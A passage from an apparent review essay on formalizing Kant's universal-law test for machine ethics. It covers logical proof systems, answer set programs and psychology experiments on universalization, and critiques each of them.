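The comparison is useful, but a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Singh checked the system against the tests while writing it, so it is unsurprising that it passes them all. The first test requires a system to be stronger than the base logic, so the base logic fails by definition. None of the eight tests requires a system to permit a harmless maxim, so one that prohibited far too much could still do well on all of them. This matters because the printed axiom seems to have this flaw.

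### Olson's rules

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, an April 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, tries to derive ineffectiveness from rules about willing and causing. Its proofs are done on paper, in a logic that adds six special rules to the usual ones for "and", "if", "everyone" and so on.

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| R1 | If an act causes an outcome, then the outcome is true if the agent does the act. |
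| R2 | An agent who wills something does not will its opposite. |
| R3 | If one thing entails another, an agent who wills the first also wills the second. |
| R4 | Willing anything at all has necessary conditions. The proofs use one of them, that the agent is alive. |
| R5 | An agent who acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose. |
| R6 | If an agent acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose. |

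Olson justifies R6 by saying that a rational agent must believe that the act is a cause of the purpose. The rule is stronger than this justification because it treats the agent's belief as fact.

To test a maxim M, the program starts from a consistent set of background facts, written Γ. It adds that the agent wills the universal law of M and that the agent wills M, then looks for a contradiction:

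M is permissible if and only if Γ, Wills(a, law of M) and Wills(a, M) do not together yield a contradiction.

Olson adds a default assumption that a maxim is impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible. Impermissible means not permissible, and an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

### The false promise, line by line

The proof against Karli's false promise to Jan needs three background facts:

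- **B1.** Somebody other than Karli also wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay causes the promiser to have travel money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3.** A person believes a promise to repay only if nobody makes false promises to repay.

It then runs as follows.

1. Suppose Karli wills the law, "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone".
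2. By B1, somebody else wills to have travel money, so under the law that person makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills that somebody makes a false promise.
3. By B3, if anybody makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. By R3, Karli wills that nobody believes them.
4. By B2, a promise that nobody believes does not cause the promiser to have travel money. By R3, Karli wills that no promise to repay causes this.
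5. A false promise to Jan is a kind of promise, so Karli wills that her false promise to Jan does not cause her to have travel money.
6. By R2, Karli does not will that her false promise causes her to have travel money.
7. Suppose Karli also wills her maxim.
8. By R6, acting on the maxim entails that her false promise causes her to have travel money. By R3, Karli wills that it does.
9. Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

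B1 to B3 are claims about what people want and believe, and none of the premises includes the claim that lying is bad. This is the approach's main appeal for Olson, who wants agents that can reach moral verdicts without a list of moral rules.

### Murder, help and two kinds of duty

Karli's plan to kill Jan for a job fails under the universal law because some rival kills Karli. Olson proves this by adding two background facts: killing a rival secures the job only if nobody kills the killer, and somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Karli then wills that murdering Jan does not secure the job, but her maxim commits her to willing that it does.

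The third maxim is to never help anyone, so as to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that every agent wills to have leisure and that every living agent has had help from someone else, at least in infancy or illness. If everyone adopted the maxim, nobody would help Karli, so by willing the law she wills a world in which she is not alive. By R4, willing anything requires her to be alive. She therefore wills both that she is alive and that she is not.

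Olson uses the difference between these cases to sort duties as Kant does. In the promise and murder cases, the agent wills both that the act causes the purpose and that it does not. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception. It gives a perfect duty, which tells the agent exactly what to avoid, such as making false promises. In the help case, the contradiction concerns something that any willing agent needs, whatever its purpose. This is a contradiction in the will, and it gives an imperfect duty to help some people some of the time. Barbara Herman classes violent acts such as murder as contradictions in the will, and Olson acknowledges the disagreement.

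The imperfect duty takes an odd form in the logic. Every obligation attaches to an act and a purpose together, so under the formula Olson derives, Karli must help somebody in order to have leisure time. Kant would hardly accept this as the reason for helping, and Olson argued for including purposes because agents should do the right thing for the right reasons.

### What the rules permit and forbid

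The following checks do not appear in Olson's paper, but they need only its rules and a few facts.

We can drop the universal law from the false promise proof and assume only that Karli wills her maxim. By R5, acting on it entails that she makes a false promise, so by R3 she wills that somebody makes one. The proof then continues as it did from line 3. Nobody believes promises, so no promise gets anyone travel money, and Karli wills that her own promise both does and does not work. Her maxim fails even if nobody else adopts it, because under B3 a single false promise destroys all belief in promises.

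B3 can also make honest maxims impermissible. Suppose Γ contains the fact that Bob once made a false promise to repay a loan. Then nobody believes promises, and no promise causes anyone to have travel money. If Karli now promises to repay Jan and intends to do so, then by R6 her promise causes her to have the money. This contradiction makes her honest maxim impermissible.

Olson partly recognizes the problem, citing Powers for the point that promising survives occasional defeats and planning to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If people stop believing promises only when most borrowers lie, Karli's own lie no longer destroys that belief, and the proof needs the universal law. But B1 would then be too weak, because it supplies only one other person who wants travel money. The proof would need a premise about how many people do. The murder and help cases are better because their contradictions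 depend on what others do under the law.

A different problem affects almost any maxim. The rules contain no times, so "Karli has travel money" is simply true or false. By R5, acting on her maxim entails doing the act, which by R6 and R1 entails the purpose, that she has travel money. By R3, she therefore wills that she has it. Suppose Γ includes her reason for wanting to act, which is that she has no travel money. Whatever Karli wills, by R3 she also wills this fact, because Γ implies it. She then wills both that she has the money and that she does not, which R2 forbids.

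This derivation uses no premise about lying, so Karli's maxim would fail in the same way if she planned to earn the money by working. An agent with an accurate record of its situation could not permissibly pursue anything it had not already achieved. Adding dates would prevent this, since having no money on Monday does not contradict having some on Friday, but the acts, the purposes and the background facts would all need them.

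Proving that a maxim is permissible is also difficult, because it requires showing that no contradiction follows from the premises. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide what follows in first-order logic, which Olson's logic includes. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

One can sometimes show that premises are consistent by describing a model in which they are all true, as Nitpick did for Singh. This method is not yet available for Olson's system, because Olson has given rules of proof but no full account of what the formulas mean in a model. The paper says that a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life acts permissibly, because the maxim would not produce a contradiction, but it does not prove this. An agent that reached its time limit before finding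 a contradiction would have to guess whether the action was permissible. It might forbid the operation if it treated every unfinished search as grounds for refusal, or allow the false promise if it treated them as grounds for permission and the limit was too short to find the contradiction.

Even with unlimited time, a maxim can pass simply because the agent knows too little. If Γ does not contain Karli's rival, the proof against murder fails. Olson adds the rival on the ground that Karli can never be certain there isn't one. Jan is probably a rival in this example anyway, but adding people to Γ on that ground is risky as a general policy. Suppose Karli gets up early to be first in the queue at a shop. Getting up early makes her first only if nobody else does the same, and she can't be certain that nobody else wants to be first. If that uncertainty allows us to add such a person to Γ, then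 under the universal law that person gets up early too, and Karli's harmless maxim fails by the same steps as murder.

The lawn example shows the opposite error, because Olson's test passes the plain maxim of crossing to save time. It does so even when "cross the seeded lawn" is written as a single act, so that the universal law sends everyone across the same grass, and the facts are properly dated. If everyone crosses and the grass dies, Karli's crossing still causes her to save time, so there is no contradiction in conception. There is no contradiction in the will either, because nobody needs a lawn to will something. Singh's test, with the weaker condition for being well formed, also passes the maxim, since everyone can cross while Karli saves time.

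Crossing the grass produces no contradiction under the practical reading, even though everyone ends up worse off. If the hundred people share the 200-unit loss equally, each gains 1 unit by crossing and loses 2 when the grass dies, so each would be 1 unit better off if nobody had crossed. The practical reading does not count that loss. But if the hundred shared a single well, each drew extra water to wash a car, and they all died when the well ran dry, R4 would produce a contradiction.

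## Universal-law tests that depend on facts and exceptions

Lending continues even though some borrowers lie and some lenders lose their money, and most people still believe most promises. A strict logic has trouble expressing generalizations like these, which allow exceptions. The causal law in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* holds that a false promise by anyone to anyone causes the promiser to have travel money, and rule R1 turns it into an implication without exceptions. If a single friend sees through the lie and the liar doesn't get the money, the law is false. The premise that one false promise ends all belief in promises errs in the opposite direction, by overstating how much a lie damages trust.

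Logic cannot settle the separate question of whether lending would survive if everyone in need of money lied. The answer depends on how many people need money, what lenders can check and what else lenders could do with their savings. A designer can leave that question out of the logic and investigate the facts, or write rules that allow exceptions.

### The generalisation principle

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim proposed a universal-law test that includes a factual question. (This is John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University, not the philosopher quoted earlier on rule consequentialism.) The test applies to action plans, which consist of an agent's reasons and the act they are meant to justify. If I take certain reasons to justify my act, consistency requires me to accept that they justify the same act for anyone to whom they apply. The generalisation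 principle therefore requires that I be rational in believing that my reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting as I do.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, write the principle as a formula. An action plan is generalisable if and only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

- a is the agent whose plan is under test, and x ranges over all agents.
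- C(x) means that all the reasons in the plan apply to x, and A(x) means that x does the act.
- C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that x regards those reasons as justifying the act. The arrow is not the "if" of ordinary logic.
- P(S) means that S is physically possible.
- ◇ₐS means that a can rationally believe S, or in other words that rationality does not require a to deny it.

In English, the formula means that the agent can rationally believe that everyone could have this plan while the agent's own reasons still apply and the agent carries out the plan. Putting a particular plan into the formula yields a "test proposition." The main example is a theft.

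1. **The plan.** Agent a would like an item on display in a shop (C₁) and can get away with stealing it (C₂), so a will steal it (A₁). The item happens to be a watch, but the plan does not mention that, because a would take anything else he wanted on the same terms.
2. **The test proposition.** Agent a can rationally believe that the following is possible: everyone steals when they want an item and can get away with it, and a wants one, can get away with it and steals it.
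3. **The evidence.** Someone asks shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. Suppose they say that they would lock the watches under glass and install cameras.
4. **The verdict.** If they did so, a could no longer get away with the theft. C₂ fails, the test proposition is false, and the plan is unethical.

The owners are asked what they would do, not whether stealing is wrong, because Kim and colleagues want to avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". The formula comes from philosophy, and surveys or machine learning supply only the facts that determine whether a test proposition is true.

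However, the formula alone does not support the verdict in step 4. It is physically possible, however unlikely, for every shop owner to leave the watches out and bear the losses. Kim and colleagues take P literally in another example, where a pedestrian dashes in front of a car and a second car follows close behind. Braking passes their test of respect for other drivers because the second car might avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable". The theft passes by the same standard. It fails only if P means something like "reasonably likely", and then someone must predict the effects of universal theft and decide what likelihood is sufficient.

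The formula also does not specify how many people can steal. If a shop's cameras cover every display case but one, almost nobody can act on the thief's plan even if everybody has it, so the person at the unwatched case gets away with the theft. Hooker and Kim exclude this possibility in their prose by supposing that many customers want a watch and could take one without being caught, but a program would need that supposition as a premise.

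### How general a plan has to be

Action plans, like maxims, can be tailored to pass a universal-law test. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss and turns on the siren. The plan "When late for my boss in heavy traffic, use the siren" passes, because drivers are seldom in that position and the city would hardly notice. Hooker and Kim therefore require plans to be maximal, meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning accurately. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect his children, the boss is not part of his reasons. His plan is to use it whenever being on time really matters, he would otherwise be late and he can get away with it. If all ambulance drivers did that, the city would crack down on siren use, so the plan fails.

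Asking whether the agent would still act if a detail were different is a better filter than looking for names. John Doe would presumably still lie for money if he were called something else. But this test needs an agent with reasons, and it is less clear what to ask about a machine. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) describe a self-driving ambulance with a separate instruction to use the siren on non-emergency trips for every pair of locations and every hour of the day. Each instruction passes the universal-law test on its own, but the plan they form together fails it. Someone has to consider the designer's purpose, which was to move patients faster, as well as the code.

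The stated purpose also decides when lying is acceptable. Lying for convenience fails the test, because nobody would believe the lies if everyone told them. According to Hooker and Kim, the office workers who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was pass it. Their purpose was to avoid tipping off the police, and a denial does that even if everyone in their position lies and the police believe none of them. If the stated purpose were "to make the police believe us", the same lie would fail.

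Crossing the lawn to save time passes here as well. Kim and colleagues' further principle, which requires an act to produce at least as much expected utility as any other ethical act open to the agent, does not rule it out. That principle evaluates individual acts, comparing one agent's options in the circumstances, including what other people expect. For example, pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it but may be fine where everyone does. When two others have crossed the lawn, a third crossing adds 1 unit, so the principle requires Karli to cross, provided this interferes with nobody's plans. The same is true when ninety-nine others are crossing and the grass will be ruined anyway.

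### McDonald's objections

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argues that this scheme requires more than machines can do. To apply the formula, a machine would have to judge what it is rational to believe, understand which conditions an agent takes as justification, and imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan. McDonald thinks these tasks require general intelligence, well beyond the pattern recognition at which neural networks excelled.

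The 2018 version has a good answer. Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer as the agent. The programmer finds the maximal plan, judges the facts and runs the test, and the machine receives only a rule that has passed. The answer is weaker for the 2021 version, where Kim and colleagues suggest that software could generate the test propositions and machine learning could help to evaluate them. Generating them is easy, since it is mostly substitution. Evaluating them is hard for a reason that has little to do with intelligence: nobody has data from a city where every ambulance used its siren on every trip. A language model can now write a plausible description of such a city, which McDonald's argument did not anticipate, but plausibility is not accuracy. (A machine need not be a moral agent for any of this. Sanwoolu argues that one can test the maxims governing an AI system without supposing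 that it meets Kant's standards for agency.)

McDonald also objects that the generalisation principle permits ignoring people in need. It rules out self-defeating plans but lacks Kant's further test of whether one could rationally will the resulting world. Kim and colleagues could correctly reply that their utility principle condemns such neglect whenever helping would do more good, but that condemnation does not depend on universal law. Separately, McDonald finds the utility principle too demanding, since a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go and buy brie does not want to hear about more beneficial errands.

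McDonald also uses brie in an objection to the principle of autonomy, which forbids plans that conflict with other people's. Two guests at a party want the last slice, and one gets there first and takes it. Nobody has done wrong, but their plans conflict. I think the principle's own definition of consistency can resolve this, because plans have conditions. If each guest's plan is "take the slice if I reach it first", the conditions cannot both hold, so the plans are consistent under that definition.

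Two more of McDonald's cases are harder. In Lock, people buy cars on terms that keep the doors locked unless the driver is about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number. In Veer, a whole society agrees that a car facing a crash may swerve into a group of pedestrians if they are fewer than the people on board. McDonald holds that both arrangements satisfy all three principles but are wrong. It is far from certain that trapping people in cars maximises utility, but the more important reply is that Kim and colleagues present their principles as necessary conditions and do not claim that the list is complete, so a wrong act that passes does not refute them. A car still has to act, however, and if its designers treat passing the tests as permission, it will swerve into the pedestrians.

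McDonald would add Kant's Formula of Humanity, under which the bystanders in Veer are treated merely as means. This is disputable, because the car would save its passengers just as well by swerving into an empty street, so the bystanders' deaths do not help save them. McDonald concedes that it is not obvious how a computer could recognise a person, or distinguish treating someone as a means from treating them merely as a means. Kim and colleagues have no ready answer, since their scheme separates facts from values and the concept of a person seems to involve both.

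### Rules that hold by default

McDonald also takes up a difficulty that Powers raised. Kant's own arguments rely on extra principles that hold in general but have exceptions. His argument against suicide, for example, relies on the claim that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Powers suggested using nonmonotonic logic to handle such exceptions, and answer set programming implements that idea. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend answer set programming for ethics because ethical rules are commonly understood as defaults.

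A short program about lending shows how it works:

```
believes(L, B) ← promises(B, L), not cheat(B).
promises(karli, jan).
promises(bob, jan).
cheat(bob).
```

The line with an arrow is a rule. It makes lender L believe borrower B if B promises to repay L and the program cannot derive that B is a cheat. The other lines are facts. The word "not" means only that the program cannot derive a statement, while a separate sign, ¬, marks a statement as false. A program called a solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy every rule and contain only what the rules support. This program has one answer set, in which Jan believes Karli but not Bob. If we delete the last line, Jan believes both.

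Bob's dishonesty therefore makes him lose his credit but does not affect Karli's honest promise, whereas the strict premise made her promise impermissible as well. A programmer can also write a constraint, a rule with nothing to the left of the arrow, which rejects any answer set where everything on the right holds. A program can have several answer sets or none.

None of this determines how many cheats lending can survive. One could add a rule that lenders stop believing all borrowers when more than half of them cheat, but that threshold would have to come from evidence or a guess.

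### Ganascia's right to lie

Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, used answer set programming to compare ethical theories on the case of the murderer at the door, with a friend hiding inside. The Kantian program contains a step of universalisation. With the names simplified and one correction, its central rules are:

```
adopts(P, tell(S)) ← adopts(i, tell(S)).
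untrusted(P) ← adopts(P, tell(lie)).
trusted(P) ← not untrusted(P).
ideal_world ← trusted(P).
← not ideal_world.
```

The top line gives every person P whatever way of answering "I" adopt. Anyone who adopts lying is untrusted, and everyone else is trusted by default. The last two lines require a world with at least one trusted person in it. (Ganascia prints the fourth line with a "not" before the trust condition. Taken literally, that would make a world ideal when somebody is untrusted, and the program would prohibit honesty and demand lies. The accompanying explanation makes it clear that the "not" is a slip.)

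If "I" adopt lying, the top line makes everyone adopt it, so nobody is trusted and the constraint removes the answer set. If "I" adopt truth-telling, everyone is trusted and the answer set survives. Since "I" must answer, the program's only solution is for "me" to give up the friend. Ganascia states this conclusion and considers it the theory's great disadvantage.

The same program allows liars, as long as "I" am not one of them. Ganascia adds a rule that Peter lies if telling the truth would lead to a murder. Peter becomes untrusted but the others stay trusted, so the constraint is satisfied. The program thus distinguishes a person who lies from a right to lie, a distinction absent from the strict proofs. But the distinction is oddly drawn, since a world of ninety-nine liars and one honest person also counts as ideal.

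The ban on lying to the murderer also depends on the top line copying "answer questions with a lie" to everyone while omitting the fact that a truthful answer here would get somebody killed. If the line also copied Peter's condition, each person would lie only when the truth would lead to a murder. In Ganascia's example, telling the truth has that consequence only for "me", so "I" would be untrusted, everyone else would be trusted, and the lie would pass. The Kantian program and Hooker and Kim's account of the Amsterdam office therefore give opposite verdicts on much the same lie because they describe it differently.

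Ganascia offers another way out, based on Benjamin Constant (1767–1830), who argued against Kant that one owes the truth only to people who deserve it. The program tells the truth by default but lies if the person asking does not deserve the truth. It concludes that someone does not deserve the truth when the worst consequence of telling it is worse than a lie. Every answer set now contains the lie. Ganascia (2007), in *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, presents such exceptions as the reason for using this kind of logic. But the exception comes from weighing the consequences of one answer, which requires a ranking in which murder is worse than lying. By default, the program treats murder as worse than any other act. Constant's rules do not include a test of what would happen if everyone made the same exception.

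### Four modules and a medical dilemma

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, wanted to shift more of the moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They divide the work among four models, so that one can change a theory without changing the rest.

- The **action model** starts from what is true at the outset and works out what happens when an agent acts. Some events are automatic and occur as soon as their preconditions hold.
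- The **causal model** traces which later events are consequences of which actions.
- The **model of the good** says which events are good or bad, by the rights they violate or the values they display. It weighs each by the number of people involved, the weight of their group and the importance of the right or value.
- The **model of the right** takes these results and marks each action as permissible or impermissible under a given theory.

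The model of the right contains eight theories, including act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism and a Kantian principle. In an example that illustrates them, a doctor simulates giving each of three experimental treatments to 100 patients. One treatment, Gamma, kills thirty patients, and thirty of the people it cures survive only because they receive organs from those who died.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Net | Act utilitarianism | Rule utilitarianism |
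|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | −5 | impermissible | permissible |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | +5 | impermissible | permissible |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | +20 | permissible | permissible |

Changing the model of the good changes some of the verdicts. If the doctor values respect for the right to life, patients left unchanged count in a treatment's favour, and act utilitarianism's verdict switches from Gamma to Alpha. Rule utilitarianism still permits all three treatments.

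The programmer declares that all three treatments are instances of a rule called "uncertain cures". The program sums the weights of the instances, −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, and forbids an action only if its rule's total is negative. Alpha kills more patients than it cures, but it passes because the programmer put it under the same rule as Gamma. It would fail under a rule of its own. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* also gives this weak test, which compares a rule with zero and never with another rule. An action that nobody has put under any rule is permissible by default.

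The framework's Kantian principle is the Formula of Humanity, so it has no universal-law test. The code forbids an action if it causes an event that involves a person and is not among the action's aims. This rule forbids all three treatments, because each kills patients the doctor meant to cure. It is closer to a ban on side effects than to Kant's ban on using people, since it would permit an assassination whose only effect on anyone is the intended death.

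The framework does not assess collective patterns, even under rule utilitarianism, the only place where one might expect it to. The program weighs each action by simulating one agent performing it alone, then adds up the weights. In the lawn example, it would give the rule "cross the lawn" a total of +100, because each of the hundred walkers gains 1 unit and leaves the grass alive if nobody else is crossing. The actual total when all hundred cross together is −100. The action model records who performs each action, so a programmer could put all the walkers into one simulation, with an automatic event that kills the grass at the eleventh crossing. The rules for weighing actions would also have to change, because they assume that each simulation contains only one action.

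## Predicting what would happen if everyone did it

Before a program can simulate all the walkers together, it needs an estimate of how many would cross. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) made that number a variable in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. These psychologists built their model to predict when ordinary people call an act wrong, but it also turns universalisation into a short calculation. The model estimates how many people would want to do the act, predicts total welfare if all of them did it, and compares that with total welfare if nobody did.

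### Counting the people who would want to

Taken literally, "what if everyone did that?" rules out dentistry, as it did for Dalrymple. Levine and colleagues avoid this by universalising the permission instead of the act, so the question becomes what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Most people already feel free to become dentists and have no wish to. The people who would act if they felt free are the "interested parties", and the model needs only their number, nᵢ:

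P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

- P(acceptable) is the probability that a person judges the act morally acceptable.
- U(n) is total welfare when n people do the act, so U(0) is the total when nobody does.
- τ sets how strongly the difference between the two totals affects the judgement.
- β sets which way people lean when the totals are about equal. A negative β favours "acceptable".

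The lawn example here uses τ = 0.05 and β = −2, chosen purely for illustration. If five people, including Karli, would want to cross, the universalised total is +5. The exponent is 0.05 × (0 − 5) − 2 = −2.25, and the probability of "acceptable" is about 90%. If all hundred would want to cross, the total is −100, the exponent is 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3, and the probability falls to about 5%. Karli's own crossing has the same effect in both cases if everyone else stays on the path, so the verdict changes only because ninety-nine other people would want to cross rather than four.

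The model compares only two worlds, so it never evaluates the rule "cross if fewer than ten have crossed", which would yield +10 however many people wanted to cross. It can also permit killing the grass. If three hundred people wanted to cross, the time they saved would outweigh the loss of the grass, giving a total of 300 − 200 = +100. A programmer must also decide whether nᵢ includes the person being judged, which the paper's examples leave unclear. If ten others want to cross, leaving Karli out gives +10 and counting her gives −189.

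### Threshold problems

The lawn is what Levine and colleagues call a threshold problem. A few people can do the act without harming anyone, but total welfare drops once the number passes through some middle range. In an aggregation problem, such as armed robbery, every additional act does about the same damage. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a side of the road, welfare is highest when everyone does the same thing. Act evaluation already condemns a lone robber or a lone driver on the wrong side, because one such act makes things worse. In a threshold problem one act makes nothing worse, so this is where universalisation and its rivals give different verdicts. (Levine and colleagues class littering as an aggregation problem, whereas Salomon's street stays as pleasant after one more wrapper. The class depends on the facts about harm.)

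They compare universalisation with four rival models. The table applies each to Karli's case, in which everyone else will in fact stay off the grass and no rule forbids crossing it.

| Model | What it looks at | Five interested | A hundred interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalisation | nobody acting against everyone interested acting | 0 against +5: acceptable | 0 against −100: wrong |
| Outcome-based | one more act, given how many people are really acting | 0 against +1: acceptable | 0 against +1: acceptable |
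| Pessimistic outcome | one more act, if everyone else who is interested also acts | +4 against +5: acceptable | −101 against −100: acceptable |
| Rule-based | whether a rule forbids the act | acceptable | acceptable |
| Norm-based | the share of people who think the act wrong | depends on the share | depends on the share |

The pessimistic model predicts that people will condemn Karli only if exactly ten others are interested. The norm-based formula contains an error as printed. Both terms in its exponent are positive, so it can never make "acceptable" the more likely verdict. The experiments instead test the idea behind the formula, which is that people condemn what others seem to condemn.

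### John and the fishing hook

Levine and colleagues first asked whether people find the reasoning convincing. They gave 130 people twelve short stories about wrongdoing, each with four possible explanations of why the act was wrong. For threshold problems, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, compared with 32% for unfairness, 20% for harm and 9% for failing to help more people. But they also accepted this explanation in 52% of responses about plainly harmful acts such as hitting someone, so people may endorse it without having used it to reach their verdict.

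The next experiment therefore measured the verdicts themselves. In its story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each catch far more. Fewer than three hooks do no damage, and more than seven wipe out the fish by the end of summer. John wants to use the hook and has asked everyone else about it. In the low-interest version, nobody else wants to use it. In the high-interest version, all nineteen others want to but have decided against it for the sake of the lake. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use it. Among 608 participants, 76% of those who read the low-interest version found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44% of those who read the high-interest version. Results were similar for stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.

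An outcome-based judge should see no difference, because one hook is harmless either way. A norm-based judge might, since nineteen people who want the hook but refuse it could seem to be following a norm. To separate the two explanations, Levine and colleagues gave another 250 people a version in which everyone is interested but the others abstain out of loyalty to traditional fishing. None of them know whether the hook endangers the fish. When too many hooks would destroy the fish, 51% of participants accepted John's plan, and when no number of hooks would, 93% did. The others' behaviour and stated reasons are the same in both conditions, so a norm alone cannot explain the gap. A fairness theory like Salomon's can, because under it, whether an act is unfair also depends on what would happen if everyone did it.

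The researchers excluded participants who failed questions about the story, including whether they accepted that nobody else would use the hook. This was reasonable, because anyone who expects others to copy John has an ordinary outcome-based objection to his using it. But the checks removed 39% of recruits from the first hook experiment and 42% from the second, so the results come from people willing to accept the premises of an artificial story.

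### Whose welfare counts

In the hook story, universal use of the hook hurts everyone and defeats John's purpose of catching more fish, so a rule utilitarian and a Kantian looking for a practical contradiction would both object. Levine and colleagues separated these two objections with a story in which John has a tour boat. A new motor oil raises his profits however many people use it, but if all the fishermen use it too, the fish die. In a separate group that rated the consequences, 90% said that John would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil.

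His maxim therefore has no practical contradiction, like crossing the lawn to save time. Most people still condemned his use of the oil when the fishermen were interested in it, with 42% finding it acceptable, compared with 71% when the fishermen had no interest. The effect of interest was about as large as in the fishing version. The judgements followed the welfare of everyone who uses the lake. This fits rule utilitarianism better than the practical reading of Kant, but Levine and colleagues point out that it would also fit a theory in which people imagine what everyone affected would agree to.

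### How well the formula fits

Levine and colleagues had 350 people (half of those recruited, after exclusions) judge the hook story six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 others interested in using the hook. In one condition, the damage began at four hooks and was complete at seven; in the other, it began at ten and was complete at thirteen. In both conditions, acceptance fell most steeply where the number of interested people passed the threshold. A statistical model that included the threshold's position outperformed one that used only the number of interested people (p = 0.013). Participants' answers about whether any rule prohibited the hook did not help to predict their moral judgements.

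Most individuals showed no such pattern. Fifty-five percent of participants found John's act acceptable at every level of interest, and 18% found it unacceptable at every level. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers. The 18% may not have been following a rule, because when another group rated the likely consequences, 14.6% thought that even one hook would make things worse.

The researchers fitted the formula only to the 27%. They tried two versions of U, an idealised one that was flat on either side of the threshold and one taken from the other group's ratings. The version based on ratings had an Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 609, against 621 for the idealised version. AIC penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. This comparison is between two versions of universalisation, so it does not rank universalisation against its rivals. Choosing people whose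 answers varied with nᵢ also excluded the outcome-based and rule-based patterns in advance. The better evidence for the model is that the answers changed at the right threshold in each condition, which the selection did not guarantee.

### Children and the stone path

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg placed universalising at the highest stage of moral development, which he thought people reached only with formal moral theory. Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged four to eleven on Boston Common. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that children use to walk home. Depending on the version, either nobody else wants a rock, or all the children do but leave the rocks alone to keep the path intact.

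Children who heard the low-interest story first were more likely to call the act "okay" than those who heard the high-interest story first (p = 0.009), and the researchers found no sign that the effect changed with age. The effect was small, though. Of the children who judged both stories, 79% gave the same answer twice, while 26 switched in the predicted direction and 11 in the other. The researchers did not vary the threshold for children, so a child who inferred a norm from the others' restraint would give the same answers. MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* adds that the children could not explain their judgements.

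### Leaving the queue

Participants in the hook experiments learned exactly how many people were interested in using one and how many hooks the lake could support. Later experiments on queues required participants to work out the consequences on their own, and also tested when people will excuse someone for breaking a rule they already accept.

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, showed people videos of eight game characters queuing for water. At a single well, the characters cause a jam if they all rush in, but along an open stream they can all drink at once. When one character left the queue, participants found it acceptable in 28% of trials where the queue was needed and 89% where it was not. The gap remained (20% against 72%) in a second experiment, where total time was the same in every scene. The other characters also had to commit to their choices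 beforehand, so the queue-jumper could not set off a rush.

Acceptance also depended on how many people actually left. Where the queue was needed, acceptance rose from 28% when only one person left to 72% when all eight did. The 2020 formula cannot produce this rise because it includes the number of people who would like to act, but not the number who do.

In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) simulated the imagined rush. Each character plans the shortest route to water, treats the others as obstacles and plans again at every step. The program averages five runs and computes a score by dividing the total time the rush saves or wastes by the time the last character needs when everyone queues. If the eight characters need 160 steps in total when they queue and 200 when they rush, and the last in the queue needs 30, the score is −(200 − 160)/30,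 or about −1.3.

Across 39 maps, these scores correlated at 0.84 with people's answers when asked what would happen if everyone felt free to leave. A separate group judged the lone queue-jumper. A model of their average judgements that combined universalisation with the actual effects of the jump had an AIC of 314. Removing universalisation raised the AIC to 326, and removing only the measure of how many places others lost raised it to 328, so people use universalisation alongside ordinary concern for those overtaken. Scoring the imagined rush by the delays it caused, instead of by total welfare, gave an AIC of 316, so the data hardly show which standard people apply to the imagined world.

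People sometimes excuse a queue-jumper who has a good reason. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, described children queuing for a snack, one of whom wants to go to the front, for instance to fetch a napkin. Their model takes into account whether self-interested people who queue repeatedly would let urgent cases through in the hope of the same favour later. This arrangement is most stable when urgent cases are neither very rare nor very common and waiting is much worse for the urgent person than for the others. The model also takes into account whether the child would get a snack without having waited for it. Its predictions correlated above 0.9 with average judgements in both experiments, although White and colleagues fitted it to those same judgements.

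These studies mostly used American participants. *How universal is universalization?*, a preprint, reports a video-game experiment with 2,652 people in 20 countries. It finds that universalising contributes to judgements about rule-breaking in every country, though more strongly in some than in others.

### Who is similarly placed, and what they want

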